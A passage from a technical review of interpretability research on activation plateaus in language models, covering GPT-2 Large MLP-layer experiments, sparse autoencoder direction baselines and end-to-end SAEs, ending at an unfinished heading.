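Three hand-picked pairs can't establish that regions follow meaning, so Janiak and colleagues also sorted many pairs of book passages by their steepest slope in Qwen2-0.5B. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently shared a last token, while those with a slope above 10 did not. They took this as quantitative evidence for the link between regions and meaning.

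The examples suggest a simpler explanation. The passages in one low-slope pair, "003:006 And when the" and "a year since, how much I am in the", have little in common except their final "the". After the first layer, only one attention block has added information from earlier tokens, so the activation still depends heavily on the last token. The two activations for "the" are therefore probably close together.

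A short path gives a nearly straight curve on almost any smooth function, even at a boundary. Suppose the output follows

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

where t is the position along a line and the boundary is at t = 0. A path from −10 to 10 gives an S-shaped relative curve with a steepest slope of 5. A path from −0.5 to 0.5 runs right across the boundary, but its steepest slope is only 1.02. A path of the same length in the flat part, from 5 to 6, has a steepest slope of 1.58, although the output changes 58 times less. A cutoff of 1.2 would therefore accept the path across the boundary and reject the one inside a stable region.

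The undivided distance, d(1), would distinguish these cases, and comparing pairs of activations that are equally far apart would also help. Without such controls, the near-straight curves for "mist" and "dust" or "breathtaking" and "spectacular" could reflect short paths between words with similar embeddings. The abstract of the workshop version, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), rightly proposes only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

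### Regions as classes of predictions

Among the dissimilar pairs, the path between "her" and "him" has a jump even though the words are closely related in meaning. The model predicts "mom" after "call her" and a full stop after "call him", presumably because "her" can also be a possessive. In all three dissimilar pairs, the top prediction changes with the last word. A stable region might then be a set of activations that lead to the same prediction, whatever the prompts mean.

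Zavatone-Veth, Yang and Rubinfien (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, found that networks trained on classification learn to stretch the space along the borders between classes. This stretching would make the output change quickly at a border and slowly elsewhere. A language model is in effect a classifier with one class per token, almost 152,000 in Qwen2, so it would be natural for its regions to sharpen in this way during training.

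At the end of the network, such classes are easy to describe. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the space of hidden states into one cell per token, and uses the gap between the two highest logits to measure how close a state is to switching. It assigns each state to the nearest token embedding, which picks the token with the highest logit only if all the embeddings have the same length. If wᵢ is the row of the output matrix that produces token i's logit zᵢ, the distance from the final activation to the border between tokens i and j is

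(zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

provided that i has the higher logit and the matrix adds no constant.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose a different measure, the Token Constraint Bound. It estimates how far the final activation can move before the list of output probabilities changes by more than a tolerance ε. For a small move, the change is at most the length of the move times ‖J‖, a measure of how steeply all the probabilities depend on the activation. The bound is therefore

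δ = ε / ‖J‖, with ‖J‖² = Σᵢ oᵢ² · ‖wᵢ − μ‖²

where oᵢ is the probability of token i, and μ is the average of the rows wᵢ, weighted by probability.

Liu and colleagues describe δ as the largest perturbation a model can withstand before its dominant prediction changes significantly, but it doesn't measure the distance to the nearest border. Suppose only two tokens are possible and their rows are a distance D apart. If the first token has probability p, then

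δ = ε / (√2 · p · (1 − p) · D)

With ε = 1, the value Liu and colleagues use, δ is 7.9/D when the probabilities are 90 and 10 percent, but a move of 2.2/D in the right direction is enough to change the top token. At an exact tie, δ is still 2.8/D, although even the smallest move can change the top token.

Their measurements on Llama-3.1-8B show the same problem. Across 309 varied prompts, δ correlated at 0.95 with the effective number of tokens that shared the probability, and at −0.40 with the gap between the top two logits. So δ tended to be large when the probability was spread over many tokens, which is when the top token changes most easily. A larger gap went with a larger δ only among 360 prompts with confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62.

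We can also learn little from the bound about plateaus in early layers. Liu and colleagues apply it to the final activation, where no layers remain to shrink a perturbation. Extending it backward through the network would give the slope of the response at the starting point, but the length of a plateau depends on how far from that point the slope becomes steep.

The top token is too crude to define a class. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was close to the average total variation (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), with a median ratio of 1.05. Small perturbations change the top token mainly at positions where the two leading tokens were almost tied. If one token falls from 34 to 33 percent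 and another rises from 33 to 34, the top token changes while the output stays nearly the same. Felicio perturbed weights and cached values, not single activations, but the point about near-ties holds whatever changes the logits.

A stable region can therefore extend across many borders where the top token changes. Finlayson and colleagues show examples in a Llama model, where the top token changes within a language-specific basin while the output stays in the same script. The output-class account is more plausible if it groups activations by their distributions over next tokens rather than by their top token.

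Separating this account from the semantic one would require new pairs of prompts, some with similar meanings but different continuations, as with "her" and "him", and others with unrelated meanings but the same distribution over next tokens. If the two activations were equally far apart in every pair, jumps only in the pairs with different continuations would show that the regions are classes of output. Janiak and colleagues' pairs can't settle this, because the paper gives top predictions only for the dissimilar ones.

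## GPT-2 Large: how MLP layers produce plateaus

The OLMo and Qwen2 experiments compared a model's early activations with its final ones, but didn't examine how the layers in between change a perturbed activation. In October 2025, Shinkle and Heimersheim followed perturbed activations through GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They found that plateaus form gradually over many layers and that the MLP blocks produce them. Their evidence for where plateaus arise in this model is fairly strong, but it doesn't establish whether plateaus are related to features.

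### Following the curve through the layers

Shinkle and Heimersheim use pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token, such as "The house was big" and "The house was in". They interpolate between the two last-token activations along an arc and plot the relative distance between a later layer's activation x and the two activations, A and B, that the original prompts produce there:

d = ‖x − A‖ / (‖x − A‖ + ‖x − B‖)

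Shinkle and Heimersheim show examples of both S-shaped and nearly straight curves but focus on pairs with a plateau, so their results explain how plateaus form but not how common they are.

The arc and the formula add almost no bend of their own. If the later layers only added the same vector to every activation, and the two starting activations were perpendicular and equal in length, d would be 0.26 a quarter of the way along the arc, close to the 0.25 that a straight line would give. If x moves sideways off the line between A and B, d shifts toward one half, which makes a plateau look less flat than it is.

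To see where the plateau forms, Shinkle and Heimersheim first kept the patched layer fixed and measured the curve at each later layer. Every layer made the curve a little flatter near the ends and a little steeper in the middle, so no single layer creates the jump.

They then kept the readout at the last layer and patched later and later layers instead. The plateaus became less flat and the boundary less sharp. Janiak and colleagues had seen something similar when they perturbed a later layer of Qwen2-1.5B. But patching a later layer changes two things at once. It leaves fewer layers after the patch, and those layers are all late in the model.

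To separate the effect of depth from that of the number of layers between patching and read-out, Shinkle and Heimersheim held that number constant and moved the window of layers through the model. Early windows sharpened the curve more than late ones, but plateaus still appeared in late windows. Longer windows gave sharper plateaus. The number of layers therefore seems to be the main factor and depth a smaller one.

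Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim cite this result as their reason for perturbing an early layer and measuring near the end of the model. The result also makes it more likely that OLMo-7B's sharper boundaries come partly from its extra layers.

### An illustration of gradual sharpening

A toy example shows how a weak effect in each layer can add up to a sharp boundary. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from measurements of GPT-2. Let t be an activation's position between the two prompts, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and let every layer apply the same map:

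t → 3t² − 2t³

The map leaves 0, 1/2 and 1 where they are. It moves every point below 1/2 toward 0 and every point above 1/2 toward 1.

| Layers applied | Position of a point that starts at 0.30 | Position of a point that starts at 0.45 | Slope at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.425 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.120 | 0.389 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.336 | 3.38 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.263 | 5.06 |

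A single layer gives a gentle S-shape that few people would call a plateau. After four layers, only points that started between about 0.40 and 0.60 end up between 0.1 and 0.9. Each layer multiplies the slope at the midpoint by 1.5, because the slope of a chain of maps is the product of their slopes.

Each layer's effect could be far weaker in a model as deep as GPT-2 Large. If each of 35 layers had a slope of 0.9 near the two ends and 1.1 at the boundary, the slopes would multiply to about 0.025 near the ends and 28 at the boundary.

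The theoretical network of Hänni and colleagues has special error-correction layers between the layers that compute. GPT-2 Large shows no sign of this separation. If its plateaus are a form of error correction, most layers probably contribute to it while also doing other work.

Depth alone doesn't produce plateaus. Nonaka's (2026) student thesis proposal, *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks*, defines a plateau as the connected set of activations around a starting point whose outputs stay within a distance r of the original output. Because each layer is continuous, some small ball around the starting point always maps into this range. Nonaka suggests that this makes it natural for plateaus to grow with the number of layers. But continuity doesn't determine how large the ball is, and a layer that doubled all distances would halve the plateau's width. Nonaka notes that the argument applies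 equally to random networks, and therefore plans to study how plateaus change during training. The nearly straight curves of untrained OLMo models suggest that training is what matters.

### Freezing attention and MLP outputs

Both attention and MLP blocks are non-linear, so either could produce a plateau. Attention uses a softmax to set the weight on each earlier token. With two tokens, the weight on one is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is its score minus the other's. If s rises evenly from −8 to 8, the weight stays below 2 percent for the first quarter of the path and above 98 percent for the last quarter.

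Shinkle and Heimersheim tested the attention and MLP blocks by freezing the outputs of one kind at a time. In one run, they replaced each attention block's output with its average over all interpolation steps. Each attention block then added the same vector at every step, so only the MLPs could bend the curve. In another run, they froze the MLP outputs in the same way and let attention vary.

Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, while freezing attention changed the curves relatively little. Together, these results indicate that the plateaus require variation in the MLP outputs, and that this variation is largely enough to produce them. Finlayson and colleagues report that their observations in models with seven to eight billion parameters also point to the MLPs.

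The test changes only the last token, and earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the perturbation never spreads to other positions. Attention might matter more in experiments that perturb every token. Averaging also blends the outputs from both sides of the boundary, creating a state that neither prompt would produce. Because freezing an MLP removes all variation in its output, the test can't identify which neurons are responsible.

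### Removing layer normalisation

Each MLP block in GPT-2 begins with layer normalisation, which is also non-linear because it divides by the standard deviation of the activation's components. Freezing an MLP's output removes any effect of the normalisation before it as well, so Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated the interpolation in a version of GPT-2 Large without layer normalisation.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues created this version from the original model in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They replaced the changing standard deviation with a fixed average, which makes each normalisation step linear. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model beyond repair, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time and fine-tuned the model after each replacement, for 600 training steps in total. The resulting model had a loss of 2.638 on held-out web text, compared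 with 2.624 for a copy fine-tuned for just as long with its normalisation intact and 2.662 for the original GPT-2 Large.

The model without normalisation gave almost the same relative-distance curves, with slightly less sharp plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that more fine-tuning might restore the sharpness, since plateaus sharpen during training. Baroni and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning did not close the gap in loss. Loss does not measure sharpness, but it seems about as plausible that layer normalisation makes a small lasting contribution to sharpness as that the model had too little fine-tuning.

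The experiment shows that a model can have plateaus without layer normalisation, but normalisation may still contribute to them in ordinary models. Shinkle and Heimersheim observed that activations become shorter near the boundary. Layer normalisation divides an activation by its standard deviation, which is smaller when the activation is shorter, so the same change has a larger effect. For example, a 20 percent drop in length makes the normalised activation 25 percent more sensitive to a sideways push. This could sharpen the boundary in a model that has layer normalisation.

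The modified model was also mostly trained with normalisation still in place. While removing it, Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that encouraged similar standard deviations across token positions. The MLPs may have taken over a task that layer normalisation used to do. A model trained from scratch without normalisation would be a cleaner test.

### Where the MLPs are most sensitive

If the MLPs create the boundary, they should respond more strongly to small input changes there than elsewhere. Shinkle and Heimersheim measured this response with the Jacobian J, a matrix whose entries give the rate at which each component of an MLP's output changes with each component of its input. They summarised the matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

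This norm peaked sharply at the point on the path where the later activations changed fastest, and the peak appeared consistently across layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim conclude that the sensitivities roughly multiply from layer to layer, as the slopes do in the toy map.

The peak was wide in early layers and narrow in later ones. It can narrow like this even if later MLPs have equally wide sensitive zones. In the toy map, all layers are identical, but a point that starts at 0.40 meets a slope of 1.44 in the first layer and only about 0.54 in the fifth, because the earlier layers have already moved it to about 0.10. The fifth layer's peak therefore looks much narrower when plotted against the starting position. Shinkle and Heimersheim give the same explanation for the narrowing in GPT-2 Large.

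The Frobenius norm is a rough measure because it includes directions that the path never takes. Suppose an MLP triples changes along one axis and halves them along another. Its Jacobian has a norm of about 3.04, even if the path runs entirely along the axis where changes shrink. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest multiplying the Jacobian by the direction of each step, which would measure sensitivity along the path.

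A low Jacobian norm also can't flatten a plateau by itself, because the MLP's output is added to the residual stream and doesn't replace it. A small difference δ between two activations becomes

δ + J · δ

after the MLP has added its output. If J is close to zero, the difference passes through unchanged. For the difference to shrink, the MLP has to add something that partly cancels it.

Relative distance can fall without such cancellation. Suppose x lies on the line between A and B, 1 unit from A and 9 from B, so d is 0.1. If later MLPs move A and B 100 units apart while x stays 1 unit from A, d falls to 0.01. The curve looks flatter although the perturbation hasn't shrunk. Finlayson and colleagues describe Shinkle and Heimersheim's result as an expansion of the regions between tokens.

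Widening the gap between activations may reduce the error's effect on later layers almost as much as shrinking the error would. If the activations grow longer as they move apart, layer normalisation makes an error of constant size matter less and less. But only shrinking the error removes the perturbation. Comparing the raw distance from x to A at successive layers would help distinguish the two mechanisms.

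### Neurons that switch at the boundary

Shinkle and Heimersheim also looked for the boundary in the behaviour of individual neurons. At each interpolation step, they recorded which neurons in each MLP had a positive output. The number of neurons that change sign between consecutive steps is a rough count of the polytope boundaries the path crosses.

Activations move faster at the plateau boundary, so they would cross more polytope boundaries there even if those boundaries were evenly spaced. Shinkle and Heimersheim therefore divided each count of crossings by the distance the MLP's input had moved. The resulting density still showed a medium-sized jump at the plateau boundary. The jump was fairly consistent across layers and did not appear elsewhere on the path or for the prompt pair without a plateau.

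This measurement shows where on the path the neurons switch, which the gate counts in Qwen2 do not. It also fits the Jacobian peak, since sensitivity changes most where neurons are near their thresholds. But as with Qwen2's gates, a change of sign only roughly marks a switch, because GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth function. Shinkle and Heimersheim propose repeating the test in the OPT models, which use ReLUs.

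In an MLP with ReLUs, the Jacobian, which measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, is a sum with one term for each active neuron, so it changes only when a neuron switches on or off. Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest that researchers could use this to predict where boundaries lie, or which directions lead to a new plateau, by calculating in advance how much each neuron contributes to the sum of the Jacobian's entries. That sum would be a poor measure of sensitivity, because large positive and negative entries can cancel. A measure such as the Frobenius norm avoids this problem, but it depends on how the active neurons combine, so researchers couldn't calculate it by adding up a fixed value for each neuron.

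Image classifiers show a similar concentration of switching neurons, which develops late in training. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 100,000 steps. After about 10,000 steps, the surfaces where neurons switch began to move away from the training images and gather near the borders between classes. Around the same time, the network started to resist small image changes designed to cause errors.

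Humayun and colleagues also trained a 12-layer GPT-style model to predict the next character in Shakespeare's texts. Late in training, fewer neurons switched near the model's inputs, and the model became more resistant to attacks on the token embeddings. This makes it plausible that the sharpening in OLMo reflects a similar migration, but confirming this would require counting sign changes along the same interpolation paths at several stages of training.

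### Magnification near decision boundaries

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues provide the closest parallel to the Jacobian peak. They measured how much a trained classifier magnifies small volumes of its input space:

√det(JᵀJ)

Here J is the Jacobian from the input to a hidden layer. A network that triples distances along one axis and halves them along another multiplies areas by 1.5.

They moved in a straight line from one image to another, such as from a handwritten 7 to a 6 or from a horse to a frog. Before training, the magnification varied along the path without a clear pattern. After training, it peaked near the middle, where the predicted class changed, and stayed relatively low near the two real images. In a 34-layer image classifier, the difference in magnification between the boundary and the real images grew from block to block, much as plateaus sharpen through GPT-2 Large.

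The Jacobian peak in GPT-2 Large could also mark a gap between real activations rather than a border between categories. Novak and colleagues found in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) that networks tend to be least sensitive near their training data, and the middle of an interpolation path may be far from the activations the model normally produces.

In image classifiers, the evidence favours class borders over unrealistic inputs as the explanation for expansion. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found no expansion between three correctly classified images of the same class, although blends of such images are also unrealistic. They did find expansion at borders where the network's prediction was wrong, so it follows the network's own classes. Ambiguous generated digits also had more expansion on average than clean ones. GPT-2 Large lacks comparable controls. The nearest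 equivalent is the pair without a plateau, but its curve could also be straight because the two activations are close together.

The pattern isn't universal even among image models. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues found it in a network trained without labels using Barlow Twins, but saw no clear pattern with SimCLR, another such method. They suspect that ordinary distances are a poor measure for SimCLR because it normalises its outputs. They examined only lines and planes through a very large input space, and the plateau experiments have the same limitation.

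Magnification near class borders could explain plateaus without superposition. The 34-layer classifier has 512 units in its last hidden layer and only ten classes, so it doesn't need superposition to separate them, though it may still use it for other internal features.

The importance of the MLPs is consistent with both general robustness and error correction. The error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues consist of ordinary neurons with thresholds, so plateaus that came from attention would have been evidence against their theory. But general robustness would also need a non-linear component, and the MLPs are an obvious candidate. Moving from "big" to "in" changes many features at once, so neither the freezing test nor the Jacobian peak can show whether the MLPs respond differently to a single feature direction than to an arbitrary one.

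## Are SAE directions more sensitive than fair baselines?

The directions in an SAE's dictionary are the obvious candidates for changing one feature at a time. Lee and Heimersheim tested them in GPT-2 small and found that moving activations along these directions changes the output more than pure noise does, but not reliably more than moving them along the difference between two random activations. They also found a flaw in the baseline that Heimersheim and Mendel used to support their claim about sensitive directions.

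### SAE dictionaries depend on their training text

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, one using the Pile, a large text collection, and the other using a million chatbot conversations. They then tried to reconstruct the model's refusal direction, the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, from as few latents as possible. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile SAE to beat a single latent from the chat SAE. The training text even mattered more than the model version, since an SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile.

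Kissane and colleagues suspect that the Pile SAE lacks a clean refusal latent because harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. The missing latent doesn't make the SAE's other latents wrong. Heimersheim worries about the reverse, that an SAE may contain a concept only because its training text does.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to take this worry seriously. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent. Each explanation was then scored by how accurately a language model could use it to judge which passages had the right tokens marked as activating the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell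 to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

A network with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so the structure these SAEs found must come from the text or the architecture. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any passage, and that a random network largely preserves this sparsity. One difference was that latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, whereas latents from trained models became less token-specific in later layers. So SAEs may well find learned features in trained models, but a high interpretability score doesn't establish that a given latent is one of them.

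Even SAEs trained on the same text can learn different dictionaries. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, shared just 30 percent of their features when they differed only in their random starting weights.

Perturbing the model gives a different kind of evidence, because the response depends on the model's weights and not on how often a concept appeared in the SAE's training data. The evidence still depends partly on text, since the perturbed activations come from a dataset. But a direction that only reflects word frequencies should have no special effect on the output.

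### Two early findings that relied on isotropic noise

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran an early test of this kind in April 2024. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each latent, he took inputs on which it was active, set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured how much the model's loss increased. These changes increased the loss more than random changes of the same size, and Lindsey concluded that the model's output is especially sensitive to SAE directions. The random changes were isotropic, meaning they favoured no direction in activation space. Lindsey called this control arguably weak and his results preliminary.

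The month before, Wes Gurnee had reported that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with their SAE reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence, depending on the layer, as replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. According to Lee and Heimersheim, this puzzled interpretability researchers, who came to call the reconstruction errors pathological.

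The two results could have the same cause, even though one seems to favor SAEs and the other seems to count against them. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the model may largely ignore the directions in which they hardly vary. An SAE learns to reconstruct real activations, so both its directions and its errors probably lie mostly where activations vary. Isotropic noise has much of its length in the directions where activations hardly vary.

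This effect could be large enough to explain Gurnee's ratios. Suppose GPT-2 responded equally to k of its 768 dimensions and ignored the others. An isotropic push would have on average k/768 of its squared length in those k dimensions, and for small pushes the KL divergence grows with squared length. If the SAE's errors lay entirely within the k dimensions, a k between about 170 and 350 would produce Gurnee's ratios even if nothing else about the errors were unusual. Gurnee listed a weak baseline among the possible explanations.

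### Five baseline directions

Lee and Heimersheim looked for a better baseline. They perturbed GPT-2 small just before layer 6 on 16,000 passages of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, about two million tokens. They measured the average KL divergence of the predictions and the average L2 distance after the last layer. A check with 15 million tokens gave the same result.

In the table, x is the activation they perturb, r is a real activation from unrelated text, and g is a random activation with the same mean and covariance as real ones. They scale every direction to length 1.

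| Baseline | Direction before scaling | Contains −x? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Random vector with no preferred direction | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | g − x | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | g₁ − g₂ | No |
| Real difference | r − x | Yes |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | No |

Heimersheim and Mendel had used the two difference directions. A push of length α along the real difference gives

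x + α · (r − x) / ‖r − x‖ = (1 − t) · x + t · r, with t = α / ‖r − x‖

which is an interpolation between x and r. Two real activations at this layer are about 82 apart, so a push of length 41 removes half of x. A push along a mixture direction leaves x in place and adds something unrelated to it.

The removed part makes up a large share of the direction. Write x = μ + u and r = μ + v, where μ is the average activation. The average cancels:

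r − x = v − u

If u and v are perpendicular and equally long, half of the squared length of v − u comes from −u. The same holds for g − x. Moving along a difference direction therefore removes what the model has just computed as much as it adds something new. An SAE direction for an inactive latent doesn't remove anything specific, so comparing the two is unfair.

At layer 6, the difference directions changed the output more than the mixtures did, for both real and random draws. Lee and Heimersheim connect this to Lindsey's finding that removing an active feature has a much greater effect than doubling it, even though both changes are the same size.

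Part of the gap might come from pushing activations in straight lines. If we ignore the shared average μ, a push of length 41 along a difference direction turns the activation by 45 degrees, while the same push along a mixture turns it by only about 35 degrees and makes it longer. Layer normalisation then removes most of the extra length, so the push along the mixture changes the activation less.

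### Why real and random mixtures look alike

With the difference directions, pushes toward real activations had a stronger effect than pushes toward random ones, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found, but this gap nearly vanished with the mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim infer that subtracting x influenced the original result, and Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the 2024 post that baseline effects may largely explain that result.

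But both difference directions contain −x, so the subtraction can't explain the gap by itself, and what replaces the removed content must also matter. A push along r − x eventually reaches r, a real activation that may lie in its own stable region and lead to a clear but different prediction, whereas a push along g − x reaches g, which no text produces. The mixtures lack this contrast because x + r₁ − r₂ is generally not a real activation either. This explanation fits the S-shaped curves between real activations in OLMo and Qwen2, but nobody has tested it on these baselines.

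For small pushes, the two mixtures would give almost the same average whether or not the model has features. At that size, the KL divergence is proportional to the variance of the logit changes. These changes are linear in the direction, so their variance is quadratic in it. The average of a quadratic function over many directions depends only on their mean and covariance, which are the same for r₁ − r₂ and g₁ − g₂. Scaling the differences to length 1 disturbs this match only slightly. Sparse features could still affect the averages at larger pushes, where the quadratic approximation fails, but the difference of two activations is less sparse than either one because it combines twice as many features.

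Mixtures are therefore useful as a baseline for other directions, but comparing the two mixtures with each other gives little evidence about whether features exist. The flaw in Heimersheim and Mendel's comparison may also have mattered less in their original setting. They perturbed only the last token, just before layer 1, while Lee and Heimersheim perturbed all tokens at later layers. In a check at layer 2, the L2 distances for differences and mixtures were much closer together than at layer 6. But real and random mixtures were still nearly equal at layer 2, so the new baseline doesn't restore the original claim.

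### Reconstruction errors

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's comparison with the new baselines. Like him, they found that SAE reconstructions changed the predictions far more than isotropic noise of the same size. At layer 6, however, SAEs with various L0 values caused nearly the same average KL divergence as the covariance-matched mixture. At other layers, the reconstructions were sometimes more disruptive than this baseline and sometimes less. Lee and Heimersheim don't know whether the variation comes from the baseline, the SAEs or particular layers of GPT-2.

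The errors are thus no longer unusual at layer 6, but they still disturb the model about as much as the difference between the activations of two unrelated texts, scaled down to the same length.

It's also doubtful that a mixture is the right baseline for an error. Lee and Heimersheim chose it because SAE errors don't necessarily involve the original activation. But if an SAE has no latent for an active feature i, its error x̂ − x contains −fᵢ(x) · dᵢ, which removes that feature from the activation. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* later supported this concern by showing that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector. A fair baseline would then have to remove some of x too, though less than a full difference direction does. Since removal tends to increase the effect, SAE errors might have a smaller effect than such a baseline.

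Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations past the reconstruction along the error direction. The KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. For ordinary SAEs, the curves were close to those for the covariance-matched mixture, and SAEs with a lower L0 had more disruptive error directions.

### SAE directions and the effect of L0

To test SAE directions, Lee and Heimersheim picked random latents that were inactive in the given passage but active elsewhere. Perturbations along these directions always changed the output more than isotropic noise did. Compared with the covariance-matched mixture, they changed it more for some SAEs and less for others, depending on the SAE's type and L0. Within every type, SAEs with a lower L0 showed larger effects. Latents that were already active generally showed the same pattern.

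This is a weak result for SAEs if their directions are meant to be single features. In the worked example with thirty active features, a push along a mixture of two activations needs to be almost eight times as long as a push along a single feature. The ratio may differ in real models, but a single feature should still need a clearly shorter push than a mixture, whatever the SAE's L0. *Finding features in transformers* describes tests on larger models in 2026 in which SAE directions also behaved much like random differences between activations.

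The effect of L0 has at least two possible explanations. An SAE limited to a few latents per activation might learn directions closer to what the model uses. Alternatively, as Lee and Heimersheim point out, it might favour the top principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. Using its few latents for those directions can reduce its reconstruction error the most. This second explanation does not involve features. One could test it by drawing random directions with the same covariance as each SAE's dictionary and checking whether they show the same dependence on L0.

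These experiments push activations the same distance along every direction, for example a length of 20, but some latents may typically have a strength of 5 and others of 50. A direction with a weak effect per unit of length could still matter a lot if its latent is usually strong. Lindsey's method avoids this problem by changing each latent in proportion to its strength, though it works only for active latents.

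### End-to-end SAEs

An ordinary, or local, SAE has to reproduce an activation as a list of numbers, however little some of them matter for the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed this training objective. Their end-to-end SAE inserts its reconstruction into the frozen model, and training minimises

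KL divergence of the outputs + φ · Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the second term penalises active latents and φ sets its weight. This SAE never has to match the original activation. It could therefore reach the right output by a route through the later layers that the model doesn't normally take, and its activations did differ much more from the original ones in those layers. Braun and colleagues also trained a third type, which has to match the activations at all later layers as well.

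The comparison used three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small. The model's loss was 3.139 without an SAE, and the three SAEs increased it by similar amounts. A latent is live if it activates at least once in a sample of 500,000 tokens.

| SAE type | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream matching | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

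The local SAE needs about two and a half times as many active latents as the end-to-end SAE to reach the same loss. This is good evidence that local SAEs use many latents for details that have little effect on the output, so we would expect end-to-end directions to be more sensitive.

Lee and Heimersheim found no advantage for end-to-end SAE directions over local ones. They compared directions from three types of SAE, each with an L0 of about 30: local, plain end-to-end, and end-to-end with downstream matching. Perturbations along the plain end-to-end directions had the smallest effect. Short perturbations had more effect along local directions than along those with downstream matching, though the gap shrank as the perturbations grew longer.

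Their explanation is that end-to-end directions are more isotropic. Braun and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between a direction and its nearest neighbour in the dictionary was 0.166 lower for the end-to-end SAE than for the local one, but only 0.04 lower with downstream matching. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that end-to-end SAEs use parts of the space where real activations rarely go. The reconstruction errors of these SAEs fit this idea. Along the error directions, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, as if training had placed the errors where they have little effect on the model's output.

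The comparison at equal L0 may be unfair, as Lee and Heimersheim acknowledge, because an end-to-end SAE preserves the model's performance better at that L0. Matching the SAEs on loss would mean using a local SAE with an L0 of about 69. Local directions become less sensitive as L0 rises, so the local SAE's advantage would shrink and might disappear. The end-to-end objective also rewards a good reconstruction as a whole and does not require each direction to have a large effect per unit of length.

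### What the average KL divergence hides

Lee and Heimersheim base their comparisons on averages over two million tokens, assuming that more important directions change the output more on average. Averaging makes the results statistically stable but discards the shape of the individual curves, which defines a plateau.

Suppose ten tokens each have a sharp boundary, where the KL divergence jumps from 0 to 1, at lengths of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. Their average rises in ten small steps and looks like a steady slope. Ten tokens with no plateau, whose KL divergence rises evenly from 0 to 1, would have almost the same average.

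Averages can also hide how many tokens respond. A direction that causes a KL divergence of 10 on 5 percent of tokens and none on the rest has the same average, 0.5, as a direction that causes 0.5 on every token. The first pattern might be typical of a real feature that matters only in certain contexts, but the two directions would look equally sensitive in a comparison of averages. Lee and Heimersheim also looked at some individual curves, where both mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic noise, though less clearly than in the averages.

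The same problem arises when averaging over latents. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found that the most sensitive directions in their experiments were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least, measured by KL divergence. If the directions in an SAE's dictionary vary that much, their average sensitivity could match the baseline even if a minority of them were real features. The 2024 experiments therefore count against the claim that SAE directions are generally features, but they can't rule out that some are.

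A distribution of plateau lengths, with one value for each token and direction, would address both problems. The experiment also lacked a positive control, a direction that researchers already had good reason to consider a feature. Lee and Heimersheim named this as a goal for future work. Without one, a modest result for SAE directions could mean either that they aren't features or that the test can't detect features.

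## Activations assembled from SAE latents

Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations along one SAE direction at a time. Another way to test a dictionary is to build a whole activation from its latents and check whether the model responds to it as it does to a real one. Giglemiani and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 small in 2024 to find out whether a real activation is just a "bag of SAE latents", a sum in which any latent could replace any other.

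In the simplest version of the error-correction theory, the rounding layer of Hänni and colleagues corrects each feature separately. It should therefore correct small errors around any combination of features, as long as few are active and they interfere little. If SAE latents are the model's features, an activation built from them in the right proportions should still have a plateau, even if no text produces that combination of latents.

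### Three recipes

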